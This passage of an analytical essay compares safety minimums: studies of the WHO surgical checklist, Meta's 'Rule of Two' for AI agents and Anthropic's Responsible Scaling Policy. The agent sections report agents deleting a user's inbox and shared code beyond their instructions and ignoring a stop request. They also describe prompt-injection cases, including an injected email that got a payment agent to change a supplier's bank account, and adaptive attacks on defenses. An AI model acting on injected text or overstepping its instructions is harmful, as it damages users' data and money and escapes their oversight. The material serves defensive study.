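*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stronger test at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart, in what is called a stepped-wedge design. The researchers could therefore compare specialties already using the checklist with those still waiting.

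Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations before the checklist was introduced and 12.4% afterwards. The rate was 11.5% when teams completed all three parts of the checklist. These numbers imply a rate of about 15% for the 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of it. That is still lower than the rate before the checklist, which suggests either that partial use helps or that something else improved at the same time.

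One weakness of the trial is that five specialties are very few to randomize. Orthopedic operations, which had relatively few complications, also made up 33% of the operations before the checklist and 55% of the fully checked ones afterwards. Haugen and colleagues corrected for this and still found a large effect, but their corrected analysis left out the 820 operations. A team may skip a check because the patient is already in trouble, so leaving those patients out could make the checklist look more effective than it is. Still, only a large bias could produce a difference this big.

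In a parallel study, the same group did not find the improvement they expected in staff attitudes to safety. If the checklist prevented complications in Norway, it apparently did so without first changing the culture of the operating room.

### Ontario and South Carolina

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in a similar period afterwards. The complication rate barely changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%. Later research on children's surgery in the province also found no improvement.

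South Carolina instead ran a voluntary program, which invited every hospital in the state to work through twelve steps towards using the checklist, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Healthcare IT News' *WHO checklist leads to fewer post-surgery deaths* reports that the hospitals adapted the list to their own needs. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), by Haynes and others, compared the 14 hospitals that finished the program by the end of 2013 with 44 that did not.

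| Study | Hospitals using the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-country study | 8 | 1.5% | 0.8% | −47% |
| Norway | 2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | −38% |
| Ontario | 101 | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| South Carolina, finished the program | 14 | 3.38% | 2.84% | −16% |
| South Carolina, all others | none through the program | 3.50% | 3.71% | +6% |

The changes in Norway and Ontario could be due to chance, and so could the slight rise in deaths at the South Carolina hospitals that did not finish. The South Carolina study estimated a 22% benefit by comparing those hospitals with the ones that did finish, so part of that figure comes from the rise.

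### Why the results differ

The Ontario study was by far the largest, so a shortage of patients doesn't explain why it found so little benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but not the near-halving of deaths seen in the eight-country study.

But Ontario's hospitals were already much safer than most of those in the earlier study by Haynes and colleagues, which had found the clearest benefit in poorer countries. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in those countries. At the four hospitals in rich countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. So the earlier study did not show that the checklist saves lives in a place like Toronto, although it did find fewer complications in rich countries. The two studies also counted complications differently. Haynes and colleagues had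 a full-time employee at each hospital looking for them, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss many.

Critics of the Ontario study complained that it was not randomized, but neither was the eight-country study, which many of them admired. They also said its results were measured too early, only three to six months after adoption. That would be a good objection if the checklist takes years to work, and the South Carolina hospitals did have three years. But Haynes and colleagues began collecting results for the eight-country study in the first week of use.

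Training and choice are the more interesting explanations. Ontario required hospitals to report that they used a checklist, whereas South Carolina's hospitals volunteered for a long program of preparation. Hospitals that finish a twelve-step program are probably well run in other ways, much as companies that seek a security certificate may be more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't establish that checklists work when people choose them and fail when governments impose them. Still, the two groups of hospitals in South Carolina had similar trends in deaths before the program started.

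Results from Michigan and Scotland don't fit the simple version either. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues) lists Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based program in Michigan's hospitals, among the failures because neither complication rates nor death rates improved. Scotland introduced the checklist through a national program, and Ramsay and colleagues (2019) estimated that it was associated with a 37% fall in deaths after surgery. The program included other safety measures, so the whole fall can't be credited to the checklist, but a government can introduce a checklist and get a different result from Ontario's.

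Reviews have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covered 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery, but Abbott and colleagues (2018) pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of death were about 25% lower with the checklist. Among the 44,814 patients they also followed in 27 countries, those whose teams used the checklist had about half the odds of dying but were just as likely to have complications. The checklist may help teams notice complications in time to treat them, or the hospitals that use it may be better at saving patients for unrelated reasons. The checklist probably prevents some deaths, particularly where care was poor to begin with, but fewer than the first study suggested.

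### Ticked boxes and spoken checks

Nobody knows how often Ontario's surgical teams did what their hospitals reported. Lucian Leape, a prominent patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial that the checklist had probably failed there because teams had not really used it. That would be an ordinary case of policy-practice decoupling, and observational studies of surgeons at work make it plausible.

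*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) reports on 142 operations at a children's hospital. According to the hospital's records, teams completed the 13 checks due before the first cut every time. Observers saw no team complete all of them, and the average team completed four. The paper attributes this to the way the hospital introduced the checklist.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used video and sound recordings of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen. The hospital had expanded the checklist to 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer.

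| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items heard on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 92% | 57% |
| Overall | 89% | 47% |

At most 53% of the ticks (47 divided by 89) can therefore correspond to something somebody said. The shortfall probably overstates how much the teams missed, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. An anesthetist who silently looked at the oximeter had done the check but got no credit for it. Other items only work if spoken, because a surgeon who expects heavy bleeding but doesn't say so hasn't warned anyone.

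The recordings also showed that half the time-outs took no more than about 42 seconds. On average, 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing during the checks, while others went on with tasks such as opening instruments. In 14 of the 45 operations, the nurse left many of the sign-in boxes empty, mostly those concerning anesthesia, so at least some of the records showed which checks were missing.

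Researchers who visited British hospitals and one in a low-income country found a similar range. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* quotes their notes from the poorer hospital, which they called Mbile. A nurse there filled in the checklist in the middle of an operation, after speaking quietly to just one junior surgeon, and put it on top of a cupboard. British staff did the checks aloud and filled in all the paperwork, but some were distracted or dismissive.

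Even a team that likes the checklist can come to use it less carefully. *Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist* describes how teams in a British pilot got faster and began to use one-word cues such as "antibiotics". One team knew the list so well that its members recited it from memory and sometimes left items out. The people running the pilot asked them to go back to using the paper copy.

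The sign-out is often the most neglected part of the checklist. Vogts and colleagues (2011) watched 100 operations at a New Zealand hospital, where teams did the sign-in 99 times and the sign-out twice. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* suggests that this happens because nothing in the operation prompts the sign-out. A surgeon knows when the first cut is coming, but an operation ends gradually, with some people leaving while others clean up.

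The same paper shows that a manager could truthfully report very different compliance figures, depending on the definition of compliance. At the hospital in the study, 93% of patients had a checklist form in their file, but staff had filled in every item on only 22% of the forms.

### Would a completed checklist have helped?

If teams often skip the checks, defenders of the checklist can explain any disappointing trial as improper use, much as the payment card industry claims that no compliant company has ever been breached. This explanation may well be right about Ontario, but it is hard to trust if people look for improper use only after seeing poor results.

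In a Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues (2012), the odds of death were 56% lower when teams completed the checklist than before the hospital introduced it, and there was no clear benefit when they left it incomplete. Incomplete checklists may have contributed to deaths, but they may also have been a result of operations going badly. A patient who dies on the operating table may never reach the sign-out, and staff who are trying to stop a hemorrhage have more urgent work than filling in a form. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but it is very hard to account for all of them.

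In a better test, observers would rate how well each hospital used the checklist before anyone looked at its death rate. The ratings would have to cover whole hospitals, because rating individual operations has the problem just described. If death rates then fell more at hospitals with good ratings than at those with poor ones, the defenders' explanation would look much stronger. In South Carolina, observers saw teams do at least 80% of the items in about half of their operations, which is much better than in Copenhagen.

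### Early and late adopters

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) found a similar difference between tailoring a program and copying it. They used survey and other data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for improving an organization's work that had spread from manufacturing to health care. Hospitals that took it up early tended to pick and adapt the practices that suited them, and they became more efficient. Later ones tended to adopt the standard version. This gave them legitimacy with outsiders, but the closer a hospital kept to the standard version, the less efficiency it gained.

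Hospitals that adopt a program early usually have a problem they want to solve, while later adopters may mostly be following a management fashion to look respectable. A manager who must set up a program by next year and has no particular problem in mind will sensibly copy the one everybody recognizes.

The hospitals in the study chose when to adopt, so the early adopters may simply have had better managers. The study also measured efficiency and legitimacy, not patient survival. Kennedy and Fiss (2009) later questioned the sharp division between the two motives, finding that early adopters of the same programs wanted both to perform better and to look good.

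Applied to the checklist, the theory would put South Carolina's volunteers with the early adopters and many of Ontario's hospitals with the late ones. This fits the results, but it would be a mistake to assume that local changes are what make a checklist work. The hospital in Copenhagen had also tailored its checklist, making it nine items longer than the original, and teams read out fewer than half of the items. In an interview about the first study, reported in *Study*, one of its researchers warned, "You can't solve every problem in health care by putting it on the checklist." Each addition may be reasonable, but a team that has to get through 15 items while the patient is arriving and people are coming and going will probably start skipping some.

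ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organization, describes a more useful change to the checklist at a children's hospital. The hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checks but had never told them what this involved. It had staff help adapt the list, defined what counted as doing each item, and settled how a team should go through it. Over two years, adherence rose from 30% of operations to 96%. The hospital had changed who did what and when, which is harder to copy from another hospital than a list of items. ECRI does not report whether fewer children had complications.

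### Attention and ticks

The surgeon Atul Gawande, who led the WHO project, said that checklists won't save lives if teams "treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). A checklist treated this way may do nothing, or it may make surgery more dangerous because people relax once they have ticked the boxes. Only in the second case would teams be treating the checklist as permission to take less care.

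These studies show little sign that the checklist made teams complacent. Ontario is the best place to look, because the province pushed every hospital to report high use and nobody checked whether teams took the checklist seriously. Deaths there fell slightly, and the study makes a rise of more than about 3% in the odds of death unlikely. Some teams may have grown complacent, but if many had, and this was killing patients, it should have shown up in 100,000 operations. At Texas City, by contrast, executives used a good injury rate as a reason to leave serious problems alone. A surgical checklist rarely gives anyone such an excuse, because the surgeon will operate anyway and will be watching the patient throughout.

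The way the checklist works may also help keep it from becoming a formality. A team has to talk to do most of the 19 items properly, and several people hear the answers. If the surgeon names the wrong knee, the nurse who prepared the other one can object. Questions such as what could go wrong today have a different answer for every patient, so a team that asks them seriously has to think about the patient in front of them. But one person can tick a box in a computer alone, the tick looks the same for every patient, and it is all that a hospital's managers or a ministry will see.

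Public reporting of completion rates is therefore a risky way to promote the checklist, because a hospital can reach 100% by ticking more boxes without doing more of the checks. *Appendix F. Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for hospitals that want to modify the checklist, includes a question meant to protect the team's conversation: whether staff are expected to read every item aloud, without relying on memory, so that everyone can hear. The guide is itself a list of boxes to tick, but a hospital could check its answers by having someone watch a few randomly chosen time-outs each month and compare them with the records. At the children's hospital Levy studied, watching any one of the 142 operations would have shown that the perfect record was wrong.

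## Meta's "Rule of Two" for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it, for example by reading files, sending email or running commands. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to watch it. In October 2025, Meta published a short rule for deciding when an agent can safely work unsupervised. Within days, Meta had to correct the rule's diagram, which had labeled a minimum standard "safe".

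### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the email or web page it is reading as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Prompt injection happens when text from a stranger contains an instruction and the agent follows it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the user's tax return to an unfamiliar address. A human assistant would find this odd, but an agent may send it.

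The programmer Simon Willison, who helped name prompt injection in 2022, described its most dangerous form in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison advised users to avoid the combination and not to trust filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

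### At most two of three

The trifecta covers only theft, but a stranger's text could also lead an agent to delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widened the list. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
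- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. A new session begins when the agent starts again without the earlier text in its context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work on its own. At a minimum, it needs supervision from a person who approves its actions or from "another reliable means of validation".

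Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies, which gives it all three properties. Limiting the assistant to any two of them stops an attacker from using it to steal the contents of the inbox, but leaves other problems.

| Properties kept | Change to the assistant | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The attacker's message never reaches it | Someone may take over a trusted sender's account |
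| A and C | It works in a test environment without the real inbox | It has nothing worth stealing | It can't do most of its job |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | The private data doesn't leave | The person may approve a draft without reading it |

Most people who want an email assistant would probably choose A and B with a person approving the drafts, because they would lose the least functionality. That assistant can still read a stranger's email, search the inbox and write to anyone, and it counts as having two properties only because a person checks the third. Human approval is therefore both a way to stay within the limit and the fallback for agents that exceed it. In either case, the protection depends on whether the person reads what they approve.

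Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent with access to some of a company's live systems. Its developers want as little human intervention as possible, so they filter out text from untrusted authors, which leaves the agent with only B and C. They then let the agent work alone because it meets the rule. Developers need some rule for when to supervise an agent, and a simple one makes sense when nobody can estimate the risks well. But a developer who learns that three properties require supervision will naturally conclude that two don't.

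### What the rule leaves out

Meta wrote that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, invented facts, excessive privileges or spam, among other things, or prevent the milder effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. It said that developers should not treat the rule as "a finish line", and that a design could satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirmed a warning. Meta called the rule "a supplement — and not a substitute" for principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

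Agents can do serious damage without an attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists internal incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. An agent could follow Meta's rule by reading only trusted text and still do either.

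### From "safe" to "lower risk"

Meta's diagram showed the properties as three overlapping circles, with the center marked "danger" and the overlaps between two circles marked "safe". Willison liked the rule "*a lot*", but in an update to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) he objected to calling the combination of A and C safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it can't see anything private. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

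Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" on the diagram. One of the people who wrote the rule accepted the criticism and said the team had meant the rule as a minimum, not as sufficient security.

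Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. If everything an agent could seriously damage counts as sensitive, then an agent without B is harmless almost by definition, and the developer has to work out in advance which systems matter. Suppose a restaurant's agent reads customer reviews and posts public replies, but can't see private data or change bookings. A developer could decide in good faith that the review page isn't a sensitive system, and change their mind only after a stranger posts a review that makes the agent insult a customer.

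The original label is a small, clear example of reification. Meta's staff knew the rule was a minimum and said so in the same post, but anyone who copied the diagram onto a slide would have left out the explanation. The correction was unusually quick and easy. Willison published his post two days after Meta's, and Meta had to change only one word, which it did before any known accident.

### Five agents that pass and a team that fails

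A developer can also apply the rule correctly to each agent and miss a danger in the whole system. For *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers, and each agent followed the rule. One agent read email, which gave it only property A. The other four had B and C, because they could see the firm's records and take actions such as approving payments, but they did not read email.

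The email agent passed text to an agent that checked invoices, and that agent passed it to a coordinator that could edit the bank's list of payees. Alhindi ran the system 40 times with an email containing a malicious note about a supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No money was lost in those runs, but the supplier's next payment would have gone to the wrong account.

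Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program, containing no language model, that copied only four fields from each invoice. In 40 more runs, no account changed. If the replacement had made no difference, all seven changes would have fallen in the original team's runs less than 1% of the time. Alhindi tested only one team, one malicious email and one rather old model, GPT-4o mini, so the rate of seven in 40 is weak evidence about other systems.

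On the better reading of Meta's rule, the coordinator did have all three properties, since a stranger's words reached it through two other agents and counted as untrustworthy input. But applying that reading requires tracing where every piece of text came from, and a developer filling in a form for each agent would probably look only at the agent's own tools.

In a separate test, Alhindi measured what least privilege adds. On a standard set of simulated banking and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every function, and 7% when it could use only those its task needed. This was a best case, because Alhindi took the list of needed functions from the test's solutions. The remaining attacks used functions the task required. For example, an agent that pays bills must be able to send money, so an attack may make it pay the wrong person.

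### How carefully people approve

The best data on human approval comes from coding agents, which may ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic first reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading the requests, because if 97% of them are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also accept 97%.

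The same article describes a better test. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People usually blame approval fatigue, in which a long series of requests wears down attention. It may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but about 83% of testers accepted the dangerous command even early on, when they can't have been very tired. Some may not have understood the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. In another 80 or so, the user had set the agent to approve everything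 automatically.

The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment. Anthropic was using the study to argue for replacing permission requests with its own automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in a low figure. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands when working with their own files, they would still miss nearly half.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Among the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

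People can do better when they get fewer requests and understand them. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones.

Another group in the experiment first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, and participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they received about 11 requests and the first group received 18. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected and so less careful, an effect that the surgical studies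 did not find. But the two designs differed in several ways, and Yan did not isolate the cause.

Many developers turn off the permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. If such an agent has all three properties, its user is ignoring Meta's minimum rather than treating it as sufficient, which is ordinary policy-practice decoupling.

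### Software that approves

Meta's rule allows other reliable means of validation besides human approval, so software could do the approving. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic reviewer, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. Anthropic had wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, but its own experiment showed that this was a low standard. In an earlier test, auto mode had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

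Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. An Anthropic engineer joked that the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". If that were true, Meta's condition for dropping its rule would be nearly met, at least for Claude Code.

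But the same models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode. Attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about two in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the result is weak evidence about the reviewer. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could keep adjusting to the current one. Willison had earlier described a study by Nasr, Carlini and others of 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to let almost no attacks through. Attackers who adapted to each defense got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

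Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that it let through 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### Two of three as clearance

Some sources present two properties as good enough. The software company Xano promotes a video about using Meta's rule "to eliminate the vulnerability". Phoenix writes in *The Lethal Trifecta* that "Any two of the three are survivable". The personal blog post *when the agent browses for you* calls any two "manageable" and links the idea to Meta's rule.

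These statements are less careless than they look, because Phoenix was writing about data theft, and completely removing one part of the trifecta does prevent that. The mistake is to extend the conclusion to every other kind of harm, much as managers did with Heinrich's accident ratio.

Other vendors and researchers kept Meta's caveats. Evoke Security (2025) called the rule a good starting point but "not enough", and complained that human approval shifts the burden to users. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents, uses the rule as one of several principles and requires every control to work even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

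The evidence that people misuse the rule is limited to a few web pages written to explain or sell something. No company is publicly known to have released an agent, or stopped looking for dangers, because the agent had only two of the three properties. But companies would normally make such a decision in a private design meeting, so the lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that this doesn't happen.

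OpenAI has used the same idea without overselling it. In June 2026 it began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry stolen data to an attacker. Willison reported that OpenAI says on its help page that the mode does not keep prompt injections out of what ChatGPT reads, and that they could still make its answers wrong.

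## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy for deciding whether to train or release a model at all. Meta's rule helps developers with a smaller decision, whether an agent can work unsupervised. Anthropic's policy was the first frontier safety framework published by a major AI company. Its early versions set thresholds that could force the company to stop. The current version mostly requires Anthropic to describe the risks and explain why it is going ahead.

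### If-then commitments

The policy's basic idea is that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before going further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed this idea with Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who later joined Anthropic. METR proposed these conditional promises because nobody can write detailed safeguards for every danger that future models might pose, and a company has little reason to pay for safeguards before it needs them.

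Anthropic paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. One threshold was the ability to seriously help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A model that could do this needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included a deployment standard to keep users from getting such help and a security standard to keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it better understood what such models would be like.

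*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

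METR's proposal did suggest an exception. A company might keep scaling if reckless competitors left it no better choice, as long as it told its staff, its board and governments that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic also kept the right to revise its policy, and the later dispute about the policy centered on that right.

### What the policy was for

Karnofsky has described three purposes for the policy. It would act as a forcing function, a public requirement that makes an organization do safety work it would otherwise postpone. It would let companies try out practices that governments could later require. And it would help people agree on which AI abilities were dangerous and what to do about them. He says getting one company to pause on its own was never a core goal.

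Karnofsky hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a floor and build on them. If they didn't, those practices might be the best anyone could get. So he, at least, saw the policy as a minimum and expected someone else to raise it.

Governments have built less on this minimum standard than Karnofsky hoped. Several now require AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but he concedes that no law comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

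Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", and it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for this. But the British government had also asked leading AI companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so the two companies might have written something similar anyway.

### Evidence that the forcing function worked

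The best evidence for the policy is Anthropic's defense against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, the company developed classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. It activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) without something like this policy. The research was only part of the work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities,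 but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. One executive was responsible for following up.

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought it met the standard. Afterwards, Karnofsky says, staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Meeting the requirement thus made safeguards harder to relax, which is close to the opposite of giving staff permission to relax them.

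The evidence comes from the people who ran the policy, and there is no Anthropic without the policy to compare against. Karnofsky is unsure whether jailbreaks in this one area deserved so much of the company's energy. Still, the account is specific, and it resembles what happened at the children's hospital, where adherence to the surgical checklist rose after managers settled who had to do what.

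The effect on security was more mixed. Much of the ASL-3 security work went into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's network. If a model's weights filled a terabyte and the network let out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy them. Karnofsky considers this focus a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

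### Nine versions

Anthropic lists each change in the changelog of the current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Thresholds, ASLs and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less specific testing rules; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
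| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped; Risk Reports and a Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; fewer staff see fully unredacted reports |

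Some of the early changes followed lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. The least serious was a round of tests that finished three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, which can make a model look weaker than it will be in use. In another area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, and Anthropic admitted that it didn't know how to measure that margin with confidence.

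Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, and version 2.0 relaxed the rules on timing and margins. That may have been right, because a rule that requires an impossible measurement will produce paperwork or violations. Anthropic also disclosed the lapses itself, before any accident, which hardly anyone did in the payment card or Nimrod cases. However, Anthropic itself decided that the rules it had fallen short of were too strict.

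### The security standard

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It changed a footnote about which thieves the security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they were working for a government.

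Anthropic said it made the change because it worried mainly about large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It also reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing the model, so excluding them would not affect the risk much.

This argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to take at face value. The old standard may have been too strict, but Anthropic had earlier chances to notice that, and it relaxed the standard when a release depended on the change. Its case would be stronger if it had made the same change six months earlier, when no release was at stake.

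According to Karnofsky, people at Anthropic also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorized access to the weights must not be able to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover such people. He believes Anthropic probably meets this weaker standard even without the network limits it worked hard on. Anthropic could truthfully announce that it met ASL-3, but only under the second interpretation.

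### Pressure to find a model below the line

People at Anthropic generally understood the later, more demanding thresholds to require security against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky did not think the company could achieve this within about two years unless it paused or did something nearly as drastic. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would require it to stop while its competitors continued.

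Karnofsky felt "enormous" pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Both statements need some discounting. He led the rewrite that abolished these thresholds, and the pressure he describes supports his case for it. He also works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But an employee gains little by telling the public that his company's safety assessments were under this kind of pressure.

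In February 2026, under the old rules, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It decided that the model could not, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have thought the chance was 40%, and Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.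 The form also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, although it received only summaries of them.

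Checking only the alarming answers biases a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose that four of the 16 think the model meets the threshold, but one of them misreads the question and ticks "Unlikely". Two of the other 12 also misread it and tick a higher answer than they meant to. A follow-up with the five people who gave high answers corrects two mistakes and leaves three. Nobody follows up with the person who wrongly ticked "Unlikely", so the survey counts three people who think the model meets the threshold when there are four.

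None of this shows that Anthropic got the answer wrong, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. The company also did more than its policy required. When it released an earlier model, it had promised to write reports on the danger of sabotage by future ones, so that it wouldn't depend on the threshold alone. In 2025 it had activated ASL-3 without establishing that Opus 4 was dangerous, because it could no longer make a good case that the model wasn't. Karnofsky said nine months later that the evidence was still unclear. A company looking only for permission to proceed would have treated that uncertainty as a reason not to activate ASL-3.

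### Version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for replacing the old design in February 2026. It could rarely tell for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become less interested in AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. And no single company could meet the requirements at the highest levels. For example, the research organization RAND had described a level of security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, but said this was "currently not possible".

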